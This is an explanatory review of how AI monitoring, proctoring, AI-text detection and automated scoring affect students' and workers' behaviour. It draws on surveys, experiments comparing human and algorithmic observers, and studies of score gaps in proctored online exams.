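# How students change their behaviour when AI systems watch and score them

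## The systems that watch and score students

Schools and universities use software to scan what pupils type and search for on school laptops, supervise exams through a webcam, mark essays, estimate whether a language model wrote them, and predict who will drop out. A school may buy such software to find children at risk of suicide, and a university may buy it to stop cheating in exams that students sit at home. Students usually know about at least some of it, and it can change how they behave. Some cheat less, while others find ways to raise their scores without learning more, change how they write, or avoid searches that might look bad. Researchers have also looked for effects on asking for help, interest in the work and trust in the institution.

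Monitoring and automated scoring are distinct, and a system can do either without the other. Monitoring means continuously or repeatedly recording what a student does, using software, cameras or logs. Automated scoring means turning recorded behaviour or finished work into a grade, rating or suspicion level without a person judging each case.

### What the systems record and who sees it

Device and account monitoring is probably the most common kind in schools. A company gains access through software on a school laptop, a browser extension, or the email and document account that the school provides. Monitoring through the account extends to any device where the student logs in, including a family computer. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) describes the usual process. The company's software scans the student's emails, documents, searches and web pages.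 When it finds something that matches its criteria for self-harm, violence or bullying, it produces a flag, an automatic report that a student's work or conduct looks suspicious or worrying. School administrators receive the flag with the student's name and the content that triggered it. Web filtering, which US law requires of schools, is milder because it blocks pages, whereas monitoring software traces what it finds to a particular student and reports it.

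Teachers can often watch students' screens themselves. The *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides* (2022) list functions that let school staff view a student's screen in real time, track logins, close browser tabs and take control of the device.

Proctoring means supervising an exam. In remote proctoring, a person may watch several candidates live over their webcams, software may record the session for an instructor to review later, or software may analyse the recording. These systems usually capture video, sound and the screen, and often add an identity check and a browser that blocks other programs. Automated versions detect a face leaving the frame, a second face, a voice, or eyes that keep moving away from the screen, and report these as a timeline of flags or an overall suspicion level. The instructor normally sees this result, sometimes after an employee of the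 proctoring company has seen it, while the candidate mostly knows only that the camera is on.

An AI-text detector, by contrast, needs no record of the student's behaviour. It estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a finished text, typically from how predictable the wording is or from patterns its makers found in large collections of human and machine writing. The teacher gets a percentage or a set of highlighted sentences. Because a finished text contains little information about how it was written, writing-process trackers record the student at work. They log keystrokes, pauses, pasted passages and revisions, and may let the teacher replay the whole composition. An essay pasted in all at once looks more suspicious than one written over three evenings.

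Automated grading, learning analytics and attention tracking all turn ordinary schoolwork into numbers. Grading software typically learns from essays that people have already marked, and predicts the mark a person would give a new one. Learning analytics combines logins, clicks, submission times and past grades into an estimate, such as a student's risk of failing. Teachers and advisers, and sometimes students, see this estimate on a dashboard. Attention and emotion trackers use a camera or body sensor to infer whether a student is concentrating, bored or confused. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026), mentions eye and body movement tracking among the tools that American school districts have adopted, along with digital hall passes that log pupils' movements around the building.

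### Observation, scoring and punishment

Observation, scoring and punishment can happen together or separately. A teacher who glances over thirty live screens observes the students without scoring them, while a detector scores an essay that no one watched the student write. Punishment is a further step that someone has to decide on or set up in advance.

Of the 14 monitoring companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined, four offer schools an individual "wellness" or "risk" score for each student, based on the student's browsing. Two say that their own staff contact the police "as needed" when a flag comes in after hours, so an officer could arrive at a family's home before anyone at the school has looked at the flag.

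More often, a teacher makes the final decision. NPR (2025) reported on a student whose teacher suspected her of using AI for an assignment about music. She denied it and wrote to the teacher through the school's online platform, asking for a check with a different detector. The teacher lowered her grade without replying, and later told the student's mother that the message had gone unseen. A different teacher with the same detector result might have asked for drafts or talked to the student first. Whatever the detector's faults, the teacher decided to treat its output as sufficient proof, and a school could forbid that without giving up the software.

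The distinction also affects what a study can show. If students score lower in a recorded exam than in an unrecorded one, the feeling of being watched or the fear of a penalty might explain it, since recording brings both. To separate the two, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other constant.

### How common they are

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights and civil liberties online, surveyed American teachers, parents and students for its October 2025 report, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). In the surveys, 89 percent of teachers and 87 percent of students said their school monitors student activity. Only 50 percent of parents said so, and another quarter were not sure. According to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, the surveys ran online between June and August 2025 and included 806 teachers of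 grades 6 to 12, 1,018 parents of children in those grades, and 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. CDT calls the samples nationally representative in its press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools Connected to Negative Effects on Students*.

The 89 percent figure is easy to misread because CDT defines monitoring broadly. The definition covers the contents of screens and emails, login times, and activity in a learning management system, the kind of platform where teachers post homework. A school that only logged sign-ins would count. The share of schools that scan private messages is presumably lower, but we can't tell from this figure by how much. The survey also measures what people believe about their school, and a teacher may not know what the district has bought.

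Among the 716 teachers who said their school monitors students, 90 percent said it does so on school-issued devices and 29 percent on students' personal devices. Half said monitoring happens only during school hours on school days, while 39 percent said it happens outside school hours.

Most of the growth in monitoring seems to have come early. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software Research Insights and Recommendations* (2021), 81 percent of teachers reported monitoring. In the four school years since then, the figure has been 88 or 89 percent, which leaves little room for growth. Monitoring of personal devices was reported by 16 percent of all teachers in 2021. The 2025 figure of 29 percent has a different base, but it equals about 26 percent of all teachers, still a clear rise if the question was worded the same way in both surveys. Reported monitoring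 outside school hours may have fallen. In the 2022 polling, only one in four teachers at monitoring schools said that monitoring stopped when the school day ended, compared with half in 2025, although the answer options appear to have differed.

O'Daffer and colleagues searched public procurement records and an index of educational technology for companies that monitor students. They began with 169 candidates and kept the 14 that monitor students' communications, social media or browsing and tie flags to named individuals. Two coders then reviewed each company's website between February and June 2024. Twelve of the 14 companies said they monitor around the clock, wherever the student is, and one more does so outside school in places that administrators choose. Ten reported using AI to produce flags; the other four described some automated process without explaining it. Only six reported having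 a team of people who review what the software flags. Five said they monitor at least some activity on students' own computers and phones, and six said they monitor at least some activity on personal accounts.

These are advertisements, as O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the counts don't weight companies by how many schools each one serves. Schools also may not use every feature they are offered. Twelve of 14 companies sell round-the-clock monitoring, yet only 39 percent of teachers at monitoring schools report any monitoring outside school hours. Either many schools leave the feature off or many teachers don't know it is on, and the two sources don't show which. O'Daffer and colleagues infer that students whose only computer comes from the school are probably monitored more heavily than classmates who own another.

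Newer numbers are scarce. In September 2026, Hurkadli and Stewart still put the share of teachers who report monitoring at 88 percent, which matches CDT's earlier rounds. They also cite a second survey in which 42 percent reported that monitoring continues off campus. That is close to CDT's 39 percent for monitoring outside school hours, though the two questions differ.

The 2025 CDT survey is again the main source on the other kinds of system. Laird and colleagues found that 43 percent of teachers regularly use an AI-text detector and another 27 percent have tried one. Forty-five percent said they use AI grading tools, though a teacher who does so may still read every essay and take only suggestions from the tool. Sixty-one percent said their school uses student data to make predictions, such as who might drop out or who is ready for college. Twenty percent said their school or district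 analyses data to predict which students are more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. About a third reported that their school tracks students' physical location through phones, laptops or digital hall passes, and a similar share reported cameras with facial recognition. These figures cover American public schools and leave out universities, where a good deal of remote proctoring takes place.

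### Proxies, reactivity and false positives

Each of these systems records a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the school cares about: eye direction for attention or honesty, clicks for engagement, predictable wording for machine authorship, a search term for suicidal intent. Proxies can raise false alarms and miss real cases. A candidate who looks at the ceiling may be thinking, and one who never looks away from the screen may be reading notes stuck to its edge. A pupil researching a history essay on wartime suicides may type the same words as a pupil in danger.

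Students also change their behaviour because they are being measured or observed, which is called reactivity. A school may want this effect, as when a camera deters someone from opening a textbook in an exam. But the camera may also make an honest candidate spend part of the exam worrying about where to look. Reactivity can also weaken the proxy, because examiners learn less from eye direction once every candidate knows that it counts.

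A false positive is a flag on a student who did nothing of the kind flagged. How often flags are false depends on the software, but it depends just as much on how common the flagged behaviour is, and people regularly overlook this second part. Take 10,000 essays and an imaginary detector that catches 90 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. (The error rates of real detectors are a separate and disputed matter.)

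| | If 10% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Other essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives (2% of these) | 180 | 198 |
| All flags | 1,080 | 288 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 69% |

The detector's error rates are the same in both columns, but the second has a tenth as many AI-written essays and about as many honest ones. If a share p of essays is AI-written, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of flags that are wrong is f(1 − p) ÷ (f(1 − p) + dp). With the numbers above, half of all flags are wrong when about 2.2 percent of essays are AI-written, and most are wrong when the share is lower. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2 percent, meaning that the detector flags 2 percent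 of honest essays, to a school where more than two thirds of flags would be wrong.

The same calculation works for a single student. In this example, a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 45 (90 divided by 2). If the teacher's estimate beforehand was one in a hundred, the flag raises it to about 31 percent, well short of proof. If the estimate was even odds, perhaps because the essay reads nothing like the student's work in class, the flag raises it to about 98 percent. The mother in NPR's story made a similar point when she said that teachers should first "get to know their level of skill".

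Her daughter's request for a second detector also has some merit. If two detectors with these error rates made their mistakes independently, and the school acted only when both flagged an essay, the 198 false positives in the right-hand column would fall to about four, while 81 of the 100 AI-written essays would still be flagged. But detectors that rely on similar cues will tend to flag the same honest writers, so a second detector would help much less than if their errors were independent. Repeated checks also raise the risk for honest students. A student who hands in 20 honest essays, each with a separate 2 percent chance of being flagged, has about a one in three chance of at least one false positive. If the detector instead reacts to a lasting feature of someone's style, the false positives will be concentrated among a few students who are flagged repeatedly.

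Several of the systems look for very rare events, which makes all this worse. Far fewer students plan an attack on their school than use a chatbot for homework, so software that predicts violence will produce mostly false positives unless its error rate is extremely low. A school might still sensibly accept many mistaken flags about self-harm if each one leads to a kind conversation with a counsellor, but flags would need to be right far more often before it sent the police. The school would have to know how often flags are right, and O'Daffer and colleagues found very little research on whether monitoring products improve outcomes for students or prevent harm.

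### The European rules

The European Union regulates some of these systems under its AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Annex III lists AI proctoring software, which monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests, as "high-risk", along with AI that evaluates learning outcomes or decides on admission. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that make them and the institutions that use them have duties that include risk management, documentation and human oversight.

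Those duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A European university is therefore barred from using software that reads boredom from students' faces, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply when it uses software that flags their eye movements in an exam. It is debatable whether an AI-text detector that a teacher runs on homework falls under an entry about tests.

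## Being watched by a machine and being watched by a person

Several experiments have found that people care whether a person or a machine is watching them, but the results conflict on which observer they mind more. The best-known theory of surveillance implies that students shouldn't care. It isn't obvious that they should, because an invigilator walking between desks and software analysing a webcam recording may look for the same conduct, and the penalty for cheating may be the same.

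### The panopticon

The theory comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. His book *Discipline & Punish* (Foucault, 1995; first published in French in 1975) takes as its model the Panopticon, a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. Light passing through each cell shows the occupant to a supervisor in the tower, while blinds and partitions hide the supervisor. Bentham wanted power to be "visible and unverifiable", meaning that the inmate always sees the tower but never knows whether anyone is looking at him. The inmate has to behave as though someone always is, so he comes to enforce the rules on himself. Foucault's examples of possible inmates include schoolchildren, who can't copy, chatter or waste time in their separate cells.

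Foucault's account predicts uniform compliance. He wrote that the Panopticon "produces homogeneous effects of power", whatever purpose it serves. He also argued that anyone could run the tower, even the director's servants, because inmates respond to the possibility of being watched and can't check who is there. Foucault had human observers in mind, but his argument extends easily to software. Pupils can see when a teacher has turned away, but they can't tell when a program is silently recording them, so the program is closer to Bentham's tower.

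Foucault's account leaves out resistance. Gallagher (2010), in *Are Schools Panoptic?*, drew on fieldwork in a primary school and found that surveillance there came and went, so children could evade it. Teachers also relied on their hearing as well as their sight. In a later essay, Gallagher (2013) described children whispering, making signals and passing notes. Foucault has a partial answer, since observation needn't be continuous as long as pupils can't tell when it stops, but in a classroom they often can. His account deals less well with the finding by McCahill and Finn, in *The Social impact of Surveillance in Three UK Schools*, that children's experience of surveillance and their responses to it varied with class and gender.

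### Reactance

Reactance is a psychological theory of resistance that Jack Brehm proposed in the 1960s. When people feel that something is taking away a freedom they thought they had, they want to restore it. They may do the forbidden thing, refuse to do what someone is pressing them to do, or criticise whoever threatens the freedom. A candidate who learns that the exam software flags people for looking away might look away on purpose or write an angry course evaluation.

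Reactance and self-policing can occur in the same person. A student may keep her eyes on the screen for two hours because she fears being flagged, then complain about the software. Complaints therefore don't show that monitoring has failed to deter anyone.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) offers an explanation for why a machine would provoke more reactance than a person. People tend to overestimate how well others can read their intentions, so they expect a human observer to understand an innocent movement, but they expect an algorithm to take it out of context. The safest response to an algorithm is then to behave in the narrow way it seems to require, which leaves people with less autonomy, the sense that their actions are their own. The paper quotes a student who told the *New York Times*, "I try to become like a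 mannequin during tests now".

### More resistance to the machine

Schlund and Zitek tested this in four experiments with 1,195 participants. In the first, 107 American adults recruited online each described one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them and one when an AI system had. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI (2.81 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger desire to resist it, for instance by criticising, gaming or avoiding it (3.54 against 2.93). But the two occasions could differ in many other ways, as they would if someone compared a speed camera with a kind manager.

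The second experiment put 157 university students, about 18 or 19 years old on average, under live observation on Zoom. Small groups spent three minutes inventing themes for a theme park. Half the students believed an AI was monitoring them, though the "AI Technology Feed" in their meeting was just an account the researchers had created. The others met a research assistant who would check on them. Every group then received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas, and each student spent five minutes alone thinking up attractions. In an optional comment at the end, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 percent of the human group. The AI group also produced fewer ideas, an average of 6.1 each compared with 8.4.

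These conditions differed in more than who was watching. The research assistant left the meeting and returned to deliver the message aloud, whereas the AI feed stayed throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed both differences in the third experiment, with 117 participants recruited at a university. The gaps between the groups shrank but remained. Seven of the 60 people monitored by the supposed AI criticised it, while none of the 57 monitored by the human did. The AI group averaged 6.2 ideas, compared with 7.7 in the human group, and reported less autonomy (3.91 compared with 4.61).

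The lower autonomy statistically explained the extra criticism but not the smaller number of ideas. This result counts against Schlund and Zitek's earlier reading of weaker performance as resistance to the observer's demand for more ideas. They suggest that people may instead have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating. Neither Zoom experiment had an unmonitored group, so it is also possible that the human observer improved people's performance and the AI had no effect on it.

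In the fourth experiment, 814 online adults imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. For some, the analysis was meant to evaluate their performance, and for others it was developmental, meaning it would give them feedback to help them improve. The averages below are on seven-point scales.

| Purpose and observer | Perceived autonomy | Intention to quit |
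|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by an algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation by a person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Developmental feedback from an algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Developmental feedback from a person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When people were monitored for evaluation, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person. They also had a stronger intention to quit under the algorithm, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the monitoring was for developmental feedback, neither difference was significant, and both slightly favoured the algorithm. The purpose of the monitoring affected expected autonomy more than the type of observer did. Using the algorithm for feedback instead of evaluation raised expected autonomy by about 0.7 points, roughly twice the gain from replacing the algorithm with a human evaluator.

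### A preference for the machine

Three years earlier, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had reported nearly the opposite in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, based on five experiments with 3,499 participants. They argued that people dislike being observed largely because the observer may think badly of them, and that an algorithm removes this worry because it doesn't form opinions of anyone.

In their first experiment, which resembles schoolwork most closely, 117 undergraduates chose how an app would track them during a standardised test in the laboratory later that week. Both versions of the app recorded time spent on questions and how often the student switched screens, and both sent feedback by text message. A computer algorithm analysed the data in one version, while a human analyst was involved in the other. About 79 percent chose the algorithm. After the test, 17 percent of those who believed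 that an algorithm alone had tracked them mentioned worries about judgment, compared with 36 percent of those who believed a person was involved, though this comparison included only 91 responses.

The second experiment presented 215 MBA students with two job offers. Both jobs required them to wear a badge that tracked their social interactions, but an algorithm handled the data at one company and an analyst handled it at the other. Students were more likely to accept the job at the algorithm's company (3.54 against 2.66 on a seven-point scale). They also expected more autonomy and less negative judgment there. In the other three experiments, adults recruited online imagined similar jobs and showed the same preference in different forms.

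People preferred the machine only in the sense that they disliked it less. Most of the acceptance scores in the imagined jobs were below the midpoint of the scale. The fourth experiment, with 1,063 adults, included a company that didn't monitor at all, and 82 percent of the people assigned to it liked their situation, compared with 47 percent of those monitored by technology and about 41 percent of those monitored by humans.

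### Why the results conflict

Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy questions from Raveendhran and Fast's and still found the opposite, so the two papers didn't simply measure different things. The difference between students and workers can't explain the conflict either, because each paper's result held in both university samples and online adults.

One possible explanation is that people accept a machine that gives feedback but resent one that evaluates them. Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment fits this well. Raveendhran and Fast also tested it in their third experiment, with 1,101 employed adults. They told some participants that the badge data would serve only the wearer's own development, and others that the company would use it for business and personnel decisions. The second group was less willing to accept tracking, but within that group, participants assigned the algorithm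 were still somewhat more willing than those assigned the human (2.91 against 2.59). The algorithm's advantage didn't change significantly with the purpose. A developmental purpose therefore makes monitoring easier to accept in both papers, but it can't by itself explain why the papers disagree about machines.

A narrower version of the idea may still hold. People may mind a machine that collects information about them much less than one that judges them. In the call centre, the algorithm's analysis was itself the evaluation, whereas in the badge experiment an algorithm analysed the data and the company then made the decisions. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that employees who accept tracking by technology might object if it made personnel decisions on its own.

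It may also matter whether a person sees the data later. If people like being monitored by machines because nobody is judging them, they should like it less once a supervisor reads the results. Raveendhran and Fast raise this possibility but didn't test it directly. Their badge experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since the algorithm kept its advantage even when the company would use the data. But a company using data is less vivid than a particular teacher reading one's search history. Since school staff usually see the flags, a pupil may worry both that the machine will misread her and that her teacher will think less of her.

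The experiments also differed in whether the machine had already judged the participants. Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked people to predict how they would feel about a future observer. Schlund and Zitek's students had just received feedback from an AI that they were falling short, and one complained that it "wasn't that accurate". Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, cite earlier research in which people quickly lost trust in algorithms after an error but readily excused the same mistake in a human. A student might therefore welcome automated monitoring at first and resent it after the first mistaken flag.

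People don't always resent harsh scoring by a machine. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which functioning AI managers scored workers more severely than human managers did and paid them 40 percent less. Workers under human managers thought the process was less fair the further their scores fell below their own estimates. This effect was weaker under AI managers. Perhaps people take a low score less personally when no person chose it. They may also have expected less fairness from a machine.

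The explanation I would give most weight to is missing from this list so far: whether the observer can take context into account.

Schlund and Zitek think this drives their results, although neither they nor Raveendhran and Fast varied whether people could explain themselves. Better evidence comes from twelve studies with over 13,000 participants, which the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) summarises. When people expected an AI to assess them, they changed their behaviour mainly by presenting themselves as more analytical and less emotional. According to PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026), this shift disappeared when the researchers asked some participants to imagine an AI that was good at reading feelings and to write down why it might be. Participants' behaviour therefore depended on what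 they believed the AI could perceive.

*Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust and fairness and more concern about privacy, and these predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. The links with trust and fairness were stronger, and the link with privacy concern was weaker, among workers who perceived more decontextualisation, meaning that the system judged their behaviour apart from its circumstances. The privacy link may have been weaker because data without context seems to reveal less about a person. These are associations between perceptions, and a worker who already distrusts a platform may notice more surveillance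 on it.

### What people do under each observer

How people feel about an observer is a poor guide to how honestly they behave. Protte and Mir Djawadi measured honesty directly in a laboratory experiment, in which 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One winner per session would receive €15 for every point reported, subject to a check. Since 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2, the researchers could tell who had lied. A winner who reported a 2 as a 6 had a 40 percent chance of a penalty that cut the prize to €15. Winners who told this lie would therefore receive €60 on average, compared with €30 for reporting the 2 truthfully.

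When students knew these rules, who did the checking made no detectable difference. About 48 percent lied when a person would check and 49 percent when a computer would, and they exaggerated by similar amounts. This supports Foucault's claim that the observer's identity doesn't matter. In other sessions, where the researchers kept the rules secret, 47 percent of the students facing the computer claimed the maximum, compared with 21 percent of those facing a person. The share who lied at all didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the liars facing the computer told bigger lies. That comparison involves only 39 liars, so it needs repeating. If it holds, a school that keeps its software's rules secret to stop students working around them may lead those who cheat anyway to cheat more boldly.

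The observer can also affect how people do the work. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told some workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time. They also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, against 10 percent in the other group, which suggests that they got more outside help, perhaps from a chatbot.

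Almog and colleagues also conclude that quality fell under the AI judge, but this depends on comparing captions of equal length. Without adjusting for length, human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT preferred the ones written for a human. Because the choice of judge also changed how long the captions were, the adjusted comparison is hard to interpret, and the difference in pasting is the more reliable result.

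### Students, workers and pupils who cannot leave

None of these experiments tested schoolchildren. University students made up Schlund and Zitek's second and third samples (though the third probably included some non-students), Raveendhran and Fast's first and second, and Protte and Mir Djawadi's. The other samples in those papers were adults who took part online, most of them imagining or remembering a situation. Almog and colleagues and van Zoonen and colleagues studied online workers. The only evidence from pupils is the school fieldwork, which doesn't compare being watched by a machine with being watched by a person.

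Several of the measures make little sense for pupils, who can't quit, choose between two employers or pick the friendlier version of an app. One result from Raveendhran and Fast's fourth experiment is therefore more useful here than their headline findings. Among people who disliked their monitored job, those tracked by technology were less inclined to quit than those tracked by a coworker, but the groups didn't differ detectably in how resigned they expected to feel or how much they wanted to seek change. If people can't leave, the advantage of being tracked by technology rather than by a person may largely disappear.

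Pupils can still complain or do less work, as Schlund and Zitek's participants did on Zoom. Those participants had nothing to lose by producing fewer ideas, but a pupil whose grade depends on the work has a reason to keep producing it, whatever she thinks of the software. Pupils are also watched for years instead of minutes, and Raveendhran and Fast expect people to pay less attention over time to who or what is tracking them.

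The app that undergraduates preferred carried no threat of punishment, and its supposed makers said it boosted test performance by 65 percent. Exam proctoring software offers an honest candidate no such help, so the students' choice is better evidence about tutoring programs that log their mistakes than about proctoring.

The same limit applies to presenting monitoring as developmental. Schlund and Zitek point out that software meant to catch unethical behaviour would be hard to present this way, and they warn of a backlash if an institution promises feedback and then uses the data to evaluate people. A school could honestly describe a writing-process tracker as developmental if students used the recordings to see how they revise, but not once a teacher had used one as evidence of cheating.

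## Why scores fall in proctored exams

Students usually score lower in an online exam when someone supervises it. The obvious reason is that supervision stops some of them from cheating, but people may also do worse because they feel watched. Schlund and Zitek's volunteers produced fewer ideas when an AI observed them than when a human did, in a task that gave them little reason to cheat. A university that overlooks this possibility may mistake lower scores among honest students for evidence that its proctoring prevents cheating.

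*Comparing Student Performance on Proctored and Non-Proctored Exams in Online Psychology Courses* (Daffin and Jones, 2018) is one of the larger comparisons. It covers 1,694 online students at Washington State University, typically working adults in their thirties and forties. Each course had several exams, and a human proctor from the university's service supervised one of them live over the student's webcam. The rules banned books and notes in every exam. Students averaged 64.4 percent with the proctor and 77.1 percent without. They spent 27.7 minutes on the exam with the proctor and 48.2 without, usually out of an allowed 60.

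In the last semester, Daffin and Jones changed which exam had a proctor, to check whether the proctored exam had been the hardest in each course. Scores on the same exam were lower with a proctor than without one in every comparison. On the third exam in abnormal psychology, for example, students averaged 59 percent with a proctor and 83 percent without. The gap was just as large in an earlier semester, when an outside company, ProctorU, supervised the proctored exams.

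Recording software produces similar gaps. Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, studied two online courses that began using software to record candidates by webcam. According to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), the study covered 648 students, and average scores were 10 to 20 points lower than in earlier terms without recording.

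Daffin and Jones suspected cheating but couldn't confirm it. Students may have used the extra 20 minutes to look up answers in a textbook, but there are also innocent explanations. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, point out that a student at home without a proctor can take a break or deal with a family interruption. A nervous student might also hurry through a proctored exam to get it over with.

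### One gap and several unknowns

Suppose students average 78 without a proctor and 72 with one. If 30 percent of them cheated when nobody was watching, and each gained 12 points, cheating raised the average by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points. The other 2.4 points of the 6-point gap come from something else, such as worse performance under observation.

In general, the gap between the unproctored and proctored exam averages equals c × b + w, where c is the share of students whom the proctor stops from cheating, b is the average number of points they would have gained by cheating, and w is the average number of points that students lose because of the supervision itself. Very different values of c, b and w can produce the same gap, so they can't be worked out from the two averages alone.

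| Share stopped from cheating | Average gain from cheating | Points due to cheating | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 12 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 7.2 | −1.2 |

In the last row, supervision must have raised scores by 1.2 points apart from its effect on cheating. That could happen if students studied harder because they knew they couldn't look anything up. A larger study would measure the 6-point fall more precisely, but it wouldn't help separate the effect of less cheating from supervision's other effects.

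The formula also oversimplifies the data. A student who tapes notes beside the screen may cheat under both conditions, and so doesn't count towards c. The remainder, w, includes the effects of anxiety, but also of browser crashes, unfamiliar rooms and the distraction of keeping one's face in the frame. It is also an average, and some people, including some disabled students, may lose far more than others.

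### What random assignment adds

A randomised trial rules out the possibility that the students with a proctor were weaker to begin with. It doesn't show whether they scored lower because they cheated less or because being watched affected their performance, since a proctor introduces both changes at once.

*Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024) reports a trial in a large economics course at a public university in Illinois in spring 2023. Students took three online midterms, each with 30 multiple-choice questions. For each midterm, a random third of the students took the exam on their laptops in a classroom with a human proctor, while the others took it at the same time without one. All students could use notes and textbooks but weren't allowed to work together. Of the 1,159 students enrolled, 567 let the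 researchers use their data.

Scores were 7.8 percentage points lower with the proctor, and this gap barely changed when the researchers compared each student's proctored score with their other scores. Judging by the averages for each exam, the gap grew over the semester.

| Midterm | Average without proctor | Average with proctor | Gap | Missing without proctor | Missing with proctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
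| First | 90.6 | 85.3 | 5.3 | 0 of 386 | 0 of 181 |
| Second | 83.1 | 74.9 | 8.2 | 2 of 373 | 25 of 194 |
| Third | 90.6 | 80.4 | 10.1 | 0 of 375 | 41 of 192 |

(The paper's text gives a gap of 16 percent for the second midterm. That figure seems to include the fact that the second midterm was harder for everyone.)

The last two columns deserve attention, but the paper doesn't discuss them. By the third midterm, about a fifth of the students assigned to a proctor have no score, while no scores are missing from the other groups. If weak students stayed away because they couldn't get help, the true gap is larger than 10 points. The absentees might also have been the most anxious students, in which case the results understate how much anxiety lowers scores. Either way, random assignment guards against bias much better in the first comparison than in the third.

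The growing gap could mean that students got better at cheating as the semester went on. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study that followed students through a semester and also found that the advantage of unproctored exams grew, along with the number of cheaters and the benefit they got from cheating. But the Illinois students each had a proctor for only one midterm, so they had no chance to get used to being proctored.

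Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by the same team, which found that scores were 11 percent lower with proctoring. The drop was larger with a human proctor than with a remote proctoring tool. This doesn't show whether people mind a human observer more than a machine, because students using the tool could stay at home, and cheating is probably harder with a person in the room.

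Alguacil, Herranz-Zarzoso and colleagues (2023), in *Academic dishonesty and monitoring in online exams*, kept more of the conditions the same. They randomly assigned students in an introductory microeconomics course to take a closed-book final exam online with or without webcam surveillance through Google Meet. Google Meet is an ordinary video-call service that wasn't built to flag suspicious conduct, so any watching was probably done by people. The students on camera scored significantly lower. Alguacil and colleagues attribute the difference to dishonesty because the conditions were otherwise identical, but the camera could have made students nervous as well as honest. They also examined anxiety and differences between the students, and concluded that dishonesty explained the lower scores better.

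### How much anxiety explains

If observation lowers scores through anxiety, anxious students should lose the most. Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues tested this with a ten-question measure of how much exams generally worry people and disrupt their thinking. With the human proctor, students with low anxiety lost about 4 points, those with moderate anxiety about 7, and those with high anxiety about 11. Only the difference between the high and low groups was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. The pattern was clearest among men.

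The paper concludes that increased anxiety explains part of the fall in some groups. But it has only one anxiety score per student, for how anxious they usually are about exams, so it can't show that the proctor made anyone more anxious. Students who fear exams may also be more tempted to get help with them, and would then lose more when a proctor makes that impossible. The results by past grades are just as ambiguous. Students with the lowest grade averages lost about 12 points and those with the highest about 4, which is what we would expect if weaker students had more to gain from a friend's answers.

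Another approach is to compare two groups that both have proctors, so that neither can cheat freely. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, did this with 631 psychology students. Human proctors from ProctorU watched 44 of them over webcams, while staff supervised the other 587 in a computerised testing centre. The groups scored almost the same, 155 and 156 out of 200, so the remote proctors didn't lower scores on average compared with people in the room. In *Remote versus on-site proctored exam*, medical exam results were also comparable whether software recorded candidates remotely or they took the exam on site. Candidates in both studies chose between the two arrangements, so those who expected to hate the webcam could avoid it.

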